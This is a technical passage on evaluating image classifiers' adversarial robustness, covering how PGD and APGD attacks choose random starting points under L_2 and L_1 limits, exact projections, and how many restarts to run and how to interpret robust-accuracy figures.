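For clean values of 0, 0.5 and 0.9, a noise vector of (−2, 2, 1) and ε = 0.5, ordinary scaling divides the noise by 6, which gives changes of −0.333, 0.333 and 0.167. Clipping reduces these to 0, 0.333 and 0.1, with a length of 0.35. Rauber and Bethge's method multiplies the noise by η ≈ 0.245, and the clipped changes are 0, 0.49 and 0.1, with a length of 0.5.

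Rauber and Bethge developed the method for noise attacks, which add random noise and take no gradient steps. A shorter perturbation makes such an attack weaker, but PGD can recover the lost length in later steps. For example, suppose that the gradient never changes and that half of its squared length lies in components that push pixels out of the box. If each step has length 0.2ε and is followed by scaling to the ball and then clipping, the perturbation settles at a length of about 0.99ε, however short it was at the start. There is therefore little reason to expect exact rescaling of the starting point to improve a PGD attack with enough steps.

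### How much the start affects the attack

The first-order estimate from the L_infinity case needs one change: the largest increase that any perturbation in the ball can produce is now ε · ‖g‖_2, from moving along the gradient itself. For a start on the surface, each coordinate has a standard deviation of ε/√d, so the typical first-order change in the loss is

(ε/√d) · ‖g‖_2 / (ε · ‖g‖_2) = 1/√d ≈ 1/55

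of the maximum. The gradient cancels out, so unlike under L_infinity the ratio is the same for every gradient. It does depend on the size of the image. For a 224 × 224 colour image, d is 150,528 and the ratio falls to 1/388.

Before any clipping, the rules compare as follows for a CIFAR-10 image:

| Starting rule | Length of δ_0 | Typical first-order change, as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
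| Surface (APGD) | ε | 1/55 |
| Uniform in the ball (Foolbox, MIT, SecML-Torch) | 0.9997ε on average | 1/55 |
| Uniform radius (PGD in Torchattacks) | 0.5ε on average | 1/96 |
| Truncated random image (Royal Bank of Canada) | ε | 1/73, around an average that need not be zero |

The last row is for the image with m = 1/16. If the direction towards mid-grey has a cosine similarity of 0.05 with the gradient, the tilt raises the loss by about 3% of the maximum on every draw, which is more than the random part usually contributes. If the cosine is -0.05, the tilt lowers the loss by the same amount. In both cases, one gradient step of 0.2ε from the clean image raises the loss by 20% of the maximum.

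APGD does not discard its starting position as quickly under L_2 as under L_infinity. Its first step again has a length of 2ε, but the projection now shrinks the whole vector instead of clipping each coordinate to an edge. If the random direction is perpendicular to the gradient, the result is

(v + 2g/‖g‖_2) · ε/√5,

so the component along the random direction v still has a length of 0.45ε. If the gradient keeps its direction, the component falls to about 0.07ε after the second step, including the attack's momentum. The position of the start is nearly gone by then.

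Ordinary PGD takes longer to turn towards the gradient. On a linear loss, a surface start perpendicular to the gradient reaches about tanh(kα/ε) of the maximum increase after k steps of size α. The Foolbox defaults for L_2 are 50 steps of 0.025ε, which cover 1.25ε in total. With these, a random start reaches 85% of the maximum, while a zero start reaches all of it after 40 steps. Doubling the number of steps raises the random start to 99%. With the Torchattacks defaults of ten steps of 0.2ε, a surface start reaches 95%, and most of that library's starts are closer to the centre and do better. Real losses curve, so these percentages do not predict success rates, but a short schedule can distort a comparison of zero and random starts under L_2, as it does under L_infinity.

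### Which differences change attack success

*Square Attack* (2019) provides the most direct comparison of L_2 starts. It introduces an attack that uses the classifier's scores but no gradients, and compares three starts: a Gaussian direction on the surface of the ε-ball, random signs of size ε/√d, and vertical stripes of the same size. The choice had little influence on the L_2 attack, unlike the L_infinity version. All three starts have length ε, so the experiment tested the pattern of the perturbation but not its length. A good start can help an attack without gradients more than it can help PGD, so the small effect is fairly good evidence that PGD is insensitive to the pattern too.

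*Low-Rank Adversarial PGD Attack* (Savostianova, Zangrando and Tudisco, 2024) compares random initialisation of PGD with initialisation from an FGSM perturbation, computed either on a standard model or on the model under test. The tests used 5,000 images each from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and ten models, eight of them adversarially trained. Robust accuracy under standard PGD did not depend on the initialisation. Starting from a complete one-step attack gave PGD no advantage, so changing the distribution of the random noise is unlikely to give it one.

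The initialisation did affect their low-rank attack, which builds the perturbation for each colour channel as a product of two thin matrices. The random version sets one matrix to Gaussian noise and the other to zero. The attack therefore begins at the clean image, but the noise limits the directions its first step can take. Starting from the model's own FGSM perturbation instead lowered robust accuracy by up to 1.8 percentage points. Standard PGD can move in any direction from the first step, which may explain why it did not benefit.

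In *The Space of Adversarial Strategies*, Sheatsley, Pauley and colleagues (2022) assembled 576 attacks from interchangeable parts, including an optional random start. On handwritten digits, with 1,000 iterations and ten trials, no L_2 attack substantially outperformed the rest. This is weaker evidence about starting points than it seems, because the loss function, optimiser and other parts varied along with the start, and the perturbation budget needed ranged from 0.12 to 0.35 on their normalised scale among the L_2 attacks that reduced accuracy below 1%. The random start clearly harmed only their L_0 attacks, which limit the number of changed values, because the noise immediately used up most of the budget.

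None of the three studies compares a uniform radius with a surface start, or advertorch's tilted start with a symmetric one. Both rules certainly change the distribution of starting points, but whether this affects robust accuracy is unknown. The tilt is the better one to test because it persists across restarts and brings them closer together, whereas the shorter Torchattacks starts mainly save the attack a few steps.

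## Choosing the starting point for an L_1 threshold

A strong L_1 perturbation changes a few pixel values by a lot, but a uniform random point in the L_1 ball changes every value by almost nothing. For a CIFAR-10 image with d = 3,072 and ε = 12, the average absolute change at such a point is

ε/(d + 1) = 12/3,073 ≈ 0.0039,

or about one grey level on the scale of 0 to 255. Even the largest of the 3,072 changes averages only about nine levels. By contrast, the perturbation that would raise a linear loss most on a mid-grey image changes just 24 values and moves each of them all the way to black or white. The mismatch grows with the size of the image. On a 224 × 224 colour image with ε = 60, the average change at a uniform point is a tenth of a grey level.

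Older L_1 attacks start from such a point anyway and rely on their gradient steps to concentrate the perturbation, while APGD uses a starting rule that produces sparse points.

### Uniform starts from Laplace noise

The standard way to draw a uniform point from the L_1 ball resembles the L_2 procedure, with Laplace noise in place of Gaussian noise:

```
1.  l   = d independent Laplace numbers, density ½ · exp(−|l_i|)
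2.  v   = l / ‖l‖_1           (point on the surface)
3.  r   = ε · U^(1/d)         (radius; U is uniform between 0 and 1)
4.  δ_0 = r · v
```

The joint density of the Laplace numbers is proportional to

exp(−|l_1|) · exp(−|l_2|) · … · exp(−|l_d|) = exp(−‖l‖_1),

so all vectors with the same L_1 norm are equally likely. Line 3 is the same as for L_2 and matters just as little in 3,072 dimensions. It is also possible to skip the radius by dividing l by ‖l‖_1 plus one extra exponential random number with mean 1, and multiplying by ε.

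Gaussian noise scaled to an L_1 norm of ε would also be a valid start, but it is not uniformly distributed over the surface of the ball. It tends to fall even farther from the corners than Laplace noise does, and its largest change to any coordinate averages about 0.018 instead of 0.034.

The advertorch library from Royal Bank of Canada uses Laplace noise but multiplies it by a radius drawn uniformly between 0 and ε. A comment in the code calls this a uniform start in the L_1 ball, the same mistake Torchattacks makes under L_2. The average L_1 norm of the start is 6 instead of 12, and the average change is half a grey level. If the user gives the threshold as a single number, the code draws only one radius for the whole batch, so every image in it starts at the same distance before clipping, and in one batch in ten that distance is below 1.2.

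After adding the noise, advertorch clips the noisy image to the valid pixel range [0, 1]. Clipping changes only values within a few grey levels of black or white. If a fraction q of the pixel values is exactly 0 or 1, clipping removes about q/2 of the starting perturbation's L_1 norm.

### How SLIDE and Maini's attack start

*Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) sets the perturbation to zero in the first line of SLIDE's pseudocode, but evaluates models with 40 restarts on handwritten digits and 20 on CIFAR-10. The pseudocode contains no randomness, so every restart from zero would produce the same run. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat, 2026) lists Laplace initialisation as part of SLIDE's released design. The pseudocode therefore probably omits the program's random start, and anyone who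 reimplements SLIDE from the 2019 paper alone would get a different attack.

Starting from Laplace noise slows SLIDE very little. Suppose each step has an L_1 norm of 0.255ε, as in Shirian and colleagues' version, and spreads it over 31 values of a CIFAR-10 image. With ε = 12, each of those values moves by about 0.1. If the start already uses the whole threshold, the projection then removes 3.06 from the total by subtracting about 0.0011 from the size of every change. The 31 new changes lose 1% of their size, while the random noise loses a quarter of its total. If the same 31 values keep the largest gradients, the noise accounts for only about 2% of the threshold after four steps, which is also how many steps a zero start needs to use up the threshold.

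By default, the L_1 attack in Maini, Wong and Kolter's *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) runs once from the clean image and once from a random point in the ball. On CIFAR-10 it takes 50 steps, each with an L_1 norm of 1, so their total length is just over four times the threshold of 12. It takes twice as many steps at test time. At each step, it draws a random whole number k between 5 and 20 and spreads the step equally over k values. Two runs from the clean image can therefore follow different paths, unlike two runs of PGD under L_infinity or L_2.

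### Projecting Gaussian noise to get a sparse start

APGD turns dense noise into a sparse starting perturbation. It draws 3,072 standard normal numbers and takes the perturbation nearest to them that lies within both the L_1 ball and the image box.

Ignoring the box, the amount λ that this projection subtracts from the size of every number has to satisfy

the sum over all i of max(|t_i| − λ, 0) = ε.

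For d = 3,072 and ε = 12, the Gaussian vector has an L_1 norm of about 2,450, some 200 times the threshold, so λ has to be large, at about 2.51. Only about 1.2% of standard normal numbers are more than 2.51 from zero, which leaves about 37 non-zero coordinates with an average change of 0.32.

The image box raises this number for most images. A value at 0.5 can move by at most 0.5, so the largest noise entries use less of the threshold, and the projection has to lower λ so that more entries remain nonzero. On a mid-grey image, λ falls to about 2.44 and about 45 values change, ten of them all the way to black or white. On an image of random pixel values, slightly more than 50 change. An all-black image is an exception, with about 36, because the negative half of the noise has no effect on it.

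The sparsity also depends on the standard deviation of the noise, which APGD's code fixes at 1. With a standard deviation of 0.1, about 290 values would remain nonzero after the projection. A description such as "Gaussian noise projected onto the L_1 ball" is therefore incomplete without the standard deviation. The standard deviation would not matter if the attack scaled the noise to length ε instead of projecting it.

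The table below compares the starting rules for a mid-grey CIFAR-10 image whose gradient coordinates follow a normal distribution. The maximum in the last column accounts for the image box.

| Starting rule | L_1 norm | Values changed | Largest change | Typical first-order change in loss, as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Laplace, uniform in the ball | 12 | 3,072 | 0.034 | 1/116 |
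| Laplace, uniform radius (Royal Bank of Canada) | 6 on average | 3,072 | 0.017 on average | 1/202 |
| Projected Gaussian (APGD) | 12 | about 45 | 0.5 | 1/17 |

The projected start changes the loss about seven times as much as uniform noise does, but it is as likely to lower the loss as to raise it because its direction is random. One SLIDE step from the clean image would achieve about 25% of the maximum increase in loss.

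A sparse start can help more where a model's gradients are flat around the clean image. Tramèr and Boneh found such a case in a digit classifier trained against L_infinity attacks with ε = 0.3. Its first layer had learned filters that do not respond to a pixel until its value exceeds a threshold, so the gradient for a black pixel is zero. An L_1 attack with ε = 10 can push individual pixels past 0.3, but the gradient does not point it toward those changes. A uniform start changes each of the 784 pixels by about 0.013 on average, and the chance that it raises any of them by 0.3 is less than 2 in 100 million. On an all-black image, a projected Gaussian start would raise about 13 pixels past 0.3.

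Maini and colleagues found that a gradient attack can fail badly on this type of model. Their L_1 PGD with ten restarts left robust accuracy at 61.8%, while the gradient-free Pointwise Attack reduced it to 5.3%. They did not try sparse starts, so it is unclear how much of this gap a better start would close.

### Sparse starts last longer

The projection subtracts the same amount from every change, so it removes dense noise quickly but leaves large changes nearly intact. APGD's first step at ε = 12 has an L_1 norm of 12 and changes 20% of the coordinates (614 values) by 0.0195 each. If the random start changed none of these values, the projection then subtracts about 0.0182 from every change. The new changes shrink to 0.0013, while a change of 0.3 from the start shrinks only to 0.28. After this step, about 93% of the perturbation's L_1 norm still comes from the random start.

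APGD's first step erases the starting position under L_infinity and leaves less than half of its length under L_2. Under L_1, the start influences the path for longer, which can help or hurt. A run that begins with 45 badly chosen values needs many updates to replace them, although APGD later speeds this up by making its steps sparser.

### Exact projection onto the ball and the box

Both the starting point and every later step of APGD depend on the exact projection that Croce and Hein derived. Let v be the proposed perturbation and γ_i the distance that value i can move in the direction of v_i before it reaches black or white. The projected change is

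z_i = sign(v_i) · max(0, min(|v_i| − λ, γ_i)).

If clipping v to the box brings its L_1 norm down to ε or less, λ is zero. Otherwise, λ is the value at which the |z_i| add up to ε. This sum falls piecewise linearly as λ rises. Its slope can change only where a coordinate leaves the edge of the box, at λ = |v_i| − γ_i, or reaches zero, at λ = |v_i|. There are at most 2d such points, so an algorithm can sort them, find the segment on which the sum equals ε and solve for λ directly. This takes time proportional to d log d.

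The older method of projecting and then clipping calculates λ without the γ_i, so it shrinks the other changes to compensate for parts that clipping to the box then removes. Croce and Hein prove that this method's result is never further from the clean image in L_1 norm than the exact projection, and is strictly closer under fairly weak conditions.

The sparsity of the step determines how much of the allowed set this keeps the attack from reaching. Croce and Hein simulated PGD steps from random points on random images. When a step changed fewer than 50 values, the exact projection stayed on the surface of the ball, while the older method landed far inside it. SLIDE changes 31 values per step, which is in the range where the older method does worst.

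At ε = 12, applying the older method to APGD's Gaussian noise would give a starting point with an L_1 norm of about 9.7 on a mid-grey image, 8.5 on an image of random values and 5.8 on a black one. Later steps mostly make up for length lost at the start under L_2, but they are less able to do so under L_1 because each new projection repeats the error. The exact projection offers little benefit for uniform Laplace noise, which is already within the ball and whose changes rarely reach the edge of the box.

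Shirian and colleagues measured a related effect when they also limited how much any single value could change. When they clipped finished APGD perturbations to 16/255 per value, 46.72% of attacks on a CIFAR-10 model succeeded. Building the limit into the projection raised this to 92.21%, because the attack could then move the excess to other values.

### Approaching from a larger ball

Even with an exact projection, a random point is a poor place to begin a short L_1 attack. Croce and Hein argue that the points with the highest loss probably lie on low-dimensional faces of the allowed set, where few values change, and that an attack may need many iterations to find them. In a larger ball, the same points lie in the interior, where the projection does not take something away from every other change each time the attack increases one. They therefore let APGD search outside the threshold first.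 With 100 iterations and ε = 12, their multi-epsilon scheme works as follows:

1. Draw Gaussian noise and project it onto the part of the ball of radius 3ε = 36 that lies in the image box. Run APGD there for 30 iterations.
2. Take the point with the highest loss so far and project it onto the ball of radius 2ε = 24. Run APGD for another 30 iterations.
3. Project the best point of that phase onto the ball of radius ε = 12 and run APGD for the remaining 40 iterations.

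Only misclassifications in the third phase count, because most earlier points are outside the threshold.

To illustrate the projections between phases, suppose that ε = 1 and the first phase ends with five changes of 0.9, 0.8, 0.65, 0.35 and 0.3, which add up to 3. Projecting onto radius 2 subtracts 0.2 from each and gives 0.7, 0.6, 0.45, 0.15 and 0.1. Without any optimisation in between, projecting onto radius 1 subtracts another 0.25, which leaves 0.45, 0.35 and 0.2 and removes the two smallest changes. The final phase therefore starts with the changes that grew largest in the larger balls. Ordinary and exact projection agree at these transitions because the point is already in the image box and the projection only moves it towards the clean image.

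The L_1 version of Square Attack, which uses no gradients, has a similar feature: it triples its candidate perturbation before projecting it.

In AutoAttack's code, the starting point can also determine how many coordinates APGD updates, which the paper's description does not make obvious. In a single-epsilon run, APGD's first updates change 20% of the coordinates. If the code receives a starting point, it instead sets the number of coordinates to update by dividing the number of non-zero changes in that point by 1.5. The multi-epsilon scheme supplies a starting point in every phase, including the first, so it never uses the 20% rule.

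Gaussian noise projected onto radius 36 changes about 127 values of a mid-grey image. The first update therefore moves about 85 values by 0.42 each, whereas the single-epsilon version moves 614 values by 0.0195 each. With phases of 30 and 40 iterations, the code recalculates the number of values to move after every update, using the best point so far, so the starting point directly determines this number only for the first update of each phase.

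The same rule can also affect experiments that pass a custom start to the function that performs a single run. A uniform Laplace start has 3,072 non-zero changes, so the first updates would move 2,048 values by about 1.5 grey levels each. A zero start has none, so the code would update only the value with the largest gradient. In a run of 100 iterations, this would last for the first four updates. Comparing starting points with this function would therefore also compare step sizes per pixel, unless the experimenter fixes the sparsity separately.

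### How much of the gain comes from the start

Croce and Hein compared multi-epsilon APGD with older L_1 attacks on 12 CIFAR-10 models, using 1,000 test images and ε = 12. On an L_2-trained model by Rice and colleagues, one 100-iteration run of multi-epsilon APGD reduced robust accuracy to 27.1%, compared with 32.3% for SLIDE. Four other gradient-based attacks left it between 35.2% and 45.2%, although one of them used nine times as many iterations.

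The table adds five other models from the same comparison: an L_2-trained model by Augustin and colleagues, an L_infinity-trained model by Carmon and colleagues, Maini and colleagues' best model for all three norms, a model by Xiao and colleagues whose defence masks its gradients, and an L_1 model by Croce and Hein. Croce and Hein trained their model with APGD after SLIDE had proved unsuitable for training.

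| Model | SLIDE, one run | SLIDE, ten restarts | Multi-epsilon APGD, one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rice, L_2 | 32.3% | 28.1% | 27.1% |
| Augustin, L_2 | 48.8% | 41.5% | 37.1% |
| Carmon, L_infinity | 19.7% | 13.6% | 13.1% |
| Maini, all three norms | 53.2% | 51.7% | 49.7% |
| Croce and Hein, L_1 | 66.6% | 65.9% | 61.3% |
| Xiao, masked gradients | 33.3% | 22.5% | 41.4% |

One run of APGD gave a lower robust accuracy than ten restarts of SLIDE on 11 of the 12 models, with a tenth of the iterations. The exception was Xiao's model, where a gradient-free attack did better than either with one run. APGD also beat a single run of SLIDE on other datasets. On an L_infinity-trained ImageNet model at ε = 60, robust accuracy was 6.3% under APGD and 11.5% under SLIDE.

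APGD differs from SLIDE in its projection and step rule as well as its starting point, so these gaps do not measure the effect of the starting point alone. Croce and Hein's other experiments help separate the three effects.

The sparsity of the step has a large effect on the measured robust accuracy. SLIDE updates 1% of the coordinates by default. On Rice's model, changing this to 0.3% raised robust accuracy from 32.3% to 37.6%, and 3% raised it to 45.2%. Both increases are at least as large as the 5.2-point gap between SLIDE and APGD. On Maini's model, updating 3% of the coordinates made SLIDE stronger, lowering robust accuracy from 53.2% to 51.7% and closing nearly half of its gap to APGD.

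Exact projection improved almost every attack that Croce and Hein tested with both methods. The gain was slight for SLIDE and for Maini and colleagues' attack but larger for APGD, especially on Rice's model.

APGD beat the older attacks even without the multi-epsilon scheme, which provided an additional gain. The single-epsilon version, which starts from a random point within the threshold, did better after 25 iterations than SLIDE or Maini and colleagues' attack did after 100. The step rule and the projection are therefore enough to explain why APGD is ahead. Croce and Hein plotted this comparison as curves without giving numbers, so the 5.2 points cannot be divided between the multi-epsilon scheme and the other two parts.

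The comparison between single-epsilon and multi-epsilon APGD also provides little evidence about random starts. The final phase of the multi-epsilon scheme begins at a point found by 60 gradient steps, which use 60% of the iterations. It is closer to a second attack than to a better way of drawing noise. None of these experiments changed only the random draw, for example by giving APGD Laplace noise while keeping its first steps equally sparse. The value of the projected Gaussian start by itself is therefore unknown.

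### L_1 attacks in 2026

*Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary Lp Norms in Adversarial Attacks* (2026) builds on APGD. It presents APGD's L_1 version as the extension that respects the image box, and describes an alternative by Boreiko and colleagues that needs no projection and works for any L_p norm with p ≥ 1. Without a projection to turn arbitrary noise into a valid perturbation, an attacker would have to draw a random start directly from the allowed set.

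In *Don't Waste the Noise* (2026), Shirian and Vadaei keep the projected start for an attack that limits both the whole perturbation and its local parts. They project a random direction onto the set of perturbations that satisfy both limits, and give competing methods the same initial perturbation where possible.

Shirian and colleagues' tests with a limit on the change to each value suggest that APGD's default L_1 search still misses perturbations that it could find. At ε = 20, APGD fooled a vision transformer on 63.50% of the ImageNet images that the model had classified correctly. The success rate rose to 78.75% when no value could change by more than 32/255. Any perturbation within this added limit is also allowed without it, so the default attack failed on many images for which a valid perturbation existed.

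The starting point may be part of the reason. Shirian and colleagues apply the stricter projection to the initial perturbation as well as to every update. For Gaussian noise projected at ε = 20 onto a mid-grey image of this size, the limit would raise the number of changed values from about 90 to about 200. On a second ImageNet model, a slightly looser limit of 64/255 gave APGD an advantage of 4 percentage points after one run, but only 2 after five runs with different random seeds. New starts therefore let the ordinary attack find some of the adversarial examples it had missed. Because the limit makes both the start and the steps denser, the experiment does not show how much each contributes to the remaining advantage.

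## Deciding how many restarts to run and how to read them

Evaluators who run an attack several times count an input as broken if any run succeeds:

```
1.  Mark every correctly classified test input as unbroken.
2.  Run the attack on the unbroken inputs from new random starts.
3.  Remove the inputs that the classifier now gets wrong.
4.  Repeat lines 2 and 3 until r runs are complete.
5.  Robust accuracy = unbroken inputs / all test inputs.
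```

Minimum-norm attacks keep the smallest successful perturbation from any run instead.

Line 5 combines the runs input by input. Suppose two runs each break 40 of 100 images, with 30 images in common. Together they break 50 images, so robust accuracy is 50%. Averaging the two runs or reporting only the stronger one would give 60%. An average does not fall as the number of runs grows, even if each run breaks new images. The main results in *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* are averages over several runs.

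Papers often count the first run as a restart, so "one restart" usually means a single run. The figures below are total numbers of runs.

### The arithmetic of rare successes

Let p be the chance that one run from a random start breaks a given input. If the starts are independent, all r runs fail with chance (1 − p)^r, so at least one succeeds with chance

1 − (1 − p)^r.

| p | 1 run | 10 runs | 100 runs | 1,000 runs | 10,000 runs |
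|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5% | 40% | 99.4% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 0.01 | 1% | 9.6% | 63% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 0.001 | 0.1% | 1% | 9.5% | 63% | almost 100% |
| 0.0001 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 9.5% | 63% |

If each run succeeds with probability p, a 95% chance of at least one success takes about 3/p runs, which is 59 runs for p = 0.05 and 2,995 for p = 0.001. By the same calculation, p could still be as high as 26% after ten failed runs, at 95% confidence. After 10,000 failed runs, the limit is 0.03%.

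The formula assumes that every run has a new starting point, which separate calls to APGD with its default seed do not provide.

The value of p also depends on the attack. A better loss function, a longer schedule or a start chosen using the model's outputs can raise it. If p is zero because the schedule is too short or the gradient has vanished, more restarts will not help.

Test sets contain inputs with very different values of p, so robust accuracy can seem to have settled long before it has. Take 1,000 images. The attack always breaks 300 and never breaks 500. It breaks another 100 with p = 0.3 per run and the last 100 with p = 0.001. The expected robust accuracy is then:

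| Runs | 1 | 10 | 20 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy | 67.0% | 60.2% | 59.8% | 53.7% | 50.0% |

The figure is still almost 10 points too high after 20 runs, but an evaluator might reasonably stop there because it falls by only 0.4 points between 10 and 20 runs.

### Clustered losses and rare starts

Mądry and colleagues found that final losses clustered tightly across 100,000 runs per image, so that many restarts seems unnecessary. The cluster appeared on both ordinary and adversarially trained networks, and the loss levelled off after a small number of steps. They conjectured that other gradient-based attacks would not find much better maxima than PGD, so a network that resists PGD should resist those attacks too.

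In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) tested defences that act on the logits and found images on which PGD succeeds only from rare starting points. Logit squeezing penalises large logits during training. Clean logit pairing penalises differences between the logits of two clean images, and adversarial logit pairing does the same for a clean image and its attacked version.

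Their test on handwritten digits used 1,000 images and an L_infinity threshold of 76.5 on the 0 to 255 scale, or 0.3 on the 0 to 1 scale. The table gives robust accuracy under three versions of PGD:

| Model | 40 steps of 2.55, 1 run | 200 steps of 50, 1 run | 200 steps of 50, 10,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| Clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
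| Adversarial training | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |
| Adversarial training with adversarial logit pairing | 96.6% | 93.8% | 85.7% |

Only the difference between the last two columns measures the effect of restarts. For logit squeezing, taking more and larger steps lowered robust accuracy by 31.6 points, from 70.6% to 39.0%, before any restart. The 10,000 runs lowered it by another 34.0 points. Comparing the default attack with the strongest one would make the effect of restarts look nearly twice as large as it is.

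The default schedule was long enough for most of these pixels, because its 40 steps cover 102 units and the image box leaves a black or white pixel a range of only 76.5. The first improvement therefore probably came from steps large enough to cross the bumps that Mosbach and colleagues saw when they plotted these models' loss.

On CIFAR-10, at a threshold of 16/255, the step schedule mattered more than the restarts. Robust accuracy for logit squeezing fell from 27.0% to 7.0% when the attack changed from the default 10 steps of size 2 to 400 steps of size 4, and 100 runs lowered it further to 1.7%. The default schedule was short here because it covered only 20 units of a ball 32 units wide. For the adversarially trained model, the longer schedule reduced robust accuracy from 16.0% to 7.6%, and 100 runs reduced it to 6.7%.

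These results are compatible with the tight clusters that Mądry and colleagues found. Their 100,000 starts are strong evidence about each image they tested, but they tested only five per dataset. In the digit experiment by Mosbach and colleagues, the attack on the adversarially trained model failed in one run but succeeded within 10,000 runs for 4.7% of the images. If 4.7% of all images are like this, a random sample of five would include none of them 79% of the time. Mądry and colleagues also did not test logit squeezing, for which the equivalent share was 34%.

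Even when the losses for an image cluster tightly across restarts, some runs can succeed and others fail if the cluster lies close to the loss at which the classifier changes its answer. This could explain part of the restart effect on adversarially trained models.

### Reading a histogram of final losses

An evaluator can check whether failed runs came close to success by attacking a single image from many starts and plotting a histogram of the final losses. With the cross-entropy loss, each value is −ln(q), where q is the probability that the classifier assigns to the correct class.

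- If the loss is below −ln(0.5) ≈ 0.69, the correct class has more than half of the probability, so the classifier is right.
- If the loss is above −ln(0.1) ≈ 2.30 and there are ten classes, the other nine classes share more than 0.9. At least one of them must have more than 0.1, so the classifier is wrong.
- Between the two values, the loss alone does not settle the matter.

With K classes, the upper value is ln(K), or about 6.9 for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. Mosbach and colleagues drew a vertical line at 2.30 in their histograms of 10,000 runs on individual digits. For some images, only a small share of the runs lay beyond the line. That share may underestimate p, since runs between 0.69 and 2.30 may also have succeeded. It is simpler to record whether each run fooled the classifier and use the histogram for the failures.

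If the runs form a narrow peak beyond the upper line, one run is enough. If there are peaks on both sides, the outcome depends on the starting point, and the share of runs in the right-hand peak indicates how many runs to use. The hardest case to see is a large peak on the left with a few runs far to the right. Ten successes in 10,000 runs make a bar that is invisible on an ordinary vertical axis, so it is safer to use a logarithmic axis or print the maximum.

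A narrow peak on the left may mean that the image is robust or that the gradient misleads the attack from every start. Plotting the loss at the starting points as well helps distinguish these cases. If the initial and final losses are nearly the same, the attack barely moved and more runs would provide little information.

Averaging final losses over many images removes most of this information. Durgule reports mean final losses of 0.388 and 0.440 for two adversarially trained clothing classifiers at a threshold of 0.1. Both means are below 0.69, but PGD broke between 11% and 15% of the images the models had originally classified correctly.

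### When robust accuracy levels off

In *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing* (2019), Shafahi, Ghiasi and colleagues tested a logit-squeezed CIFAR-10 model with up to nine runs of 20-step PGD at a threshold of 8/255. Robust accuracy fell from 52.3% after one run to 50.84% after two, 50.21% after five and 49.86% after eight, and was still 49.86% after nine. They concluded that restarts did not significantly reduce the model's robustness.

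Nine runs are too few for a strong conclusion about rare starts, because they have only a 0.9% chance of breaking an image with p = 0.001. The attack itself could also be improved. With a loss based on the gap between logits, a single 20-step run reached 49.73%, slightly below the 49.86% from nine runs with cross-entropy. More steps with this loss lowered the figure to 45.33% at 40 steps, 42.36% at 100 and 40.94% at 1,000. The 49.86% was therefore the limit of a short attack with one particular loss, almost 9 points above what a longer attack achieved.

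*Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika, 2019) shows the opposite pattern. They adversarially trained a model on small ImageNet images, then adapted it to CIFAR-10. Increasing PGD from 20 to 100 steps lowered robust accuracy only from 57.4% to 57.2%, but an outside evaluation by Marius Mosbach, with 100 steps and 1,000 restarts, found 52.9%.

However, Mosbach used a subset of 1,000 test images, and a different subset of that size would typically move the result by about 1.6 points. The 4.3-point gap is probably too large to be explained by the choice of subset alone, but the true effect of the restarts could be anywhere from about 1 to 7 points. A single-run result on the same 1,000 images would have removed most of this uncertainty.

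An evaluator can estimate the value of another run without waiting for the curve to flatten, provided all r attacks are run on every image, including those already broken. The number of images that exactly one run broke, divided by r, estimates how many new images the last run broke. If 18 images were each broken by exactly one of nine runs, the next few runs should each break at most about two more. The estimate is of little use for images that a single run breaks with probability p = 0.001, because nine runs will almost always miss them.

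### Steps or restarts

For a fixed number of gradient computations, more runs mean fewer steps per run. Write p(T) for the chance that one run of T steps breaks an image. Two runs of T steps are better than one run of 2T steps if

2p(T) − p(T)² > p(2T).

When p is small, a second start is therefore better than doubling the steps, unless doubling them roughly doubles p. Suppose the budget is 200 steps per image, and p is 0.02 after 20 steps and 0.10 after 100 steps, with no improvement after that. The chance of success is 18.3% with ten runs of 20 steps, 19.0% with two runs of 100 steps and 10.0% with one run of 200 steps. Two runs do best because most successful runs need more than 20 steps, but none needs more than 100.

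It makes sense to set the step size and run length before adding restarts, as Mosbach and colleagues did with a grid of step sizes and iteration counts. Once longer runs stop succeeding on additional images, the rest of the budget can go to restarts.

Most of that budget goes to robust images, because testing stops on an image once an attack succeeds. On Mosbach and colleagues' adversarially trained digit model, 880 of the 1,000 images survived all 10,000 runs of 200 steps. Those 880 images required 1.76 billion gradient computations, whereas the default attack needed at most 40,000 for the whole set. A plan that needs less computation is to run a moderate number of restarts on the full test set and thousands on a random subset, and to report the single-run result on that subset too.

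Another option is to add randomness within a run. *WITCHcraft* (Chiang, Geiping and colleagues, 2019) multiplies each pixel's sign step by a random size between 0 and 2a, drawn anew at every step. The average step size is a, as in PGD with step size a, but pixels no longer all move by the same amount and the attack is less likely to cycle. The attack still starts at a random point.

They tested the method on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model released by Mądry's group:

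| Attack | Gradient steps per surviving image | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, 20 steps | 20 | 47.04% |
| Random step sizes, 20 steps | 20 | 45.92% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 100 | 45.29% |
| Random step sizes, 100 steps | 100 | 45.20% |
| PGD, 20 steps, 10 runs | 200 | 45.21% |

With 20 steps, random step sizes gave about 60% of the improvement from ten runs, using a tenth of the computation. With 100 steps, their advantage over PGD nearly disappeared. One run of 100 steps was almost as strong as ten runs of 20 steps and used half the computation, so there is little reason to prefer many short runs on this model.

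The benefit lasted longer on handwritten digits. Robust accuracy was 91.91% after 500 ordinary steps and 91.00% after 500 steps of random size. Chiang and colleagues also varied the average step size and found that tuning improved ordinary PGD, so part of the gain at the standard setting came from a poor choice of step size. But on the digits, every setting of their method beat every setting of PGD. Using random step sizes can replace some restarts in a short attack, but these results do not show that it finds starts as rare as one in 10,000.

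### Restarts against randomised models

Some classifiers add random noise to their internal features, so the same image can receive different labels on different evaluations. Restarts then give the model more opportunities to make a mistake by chance, and the counting procedure above records each mistake as a successful attack.

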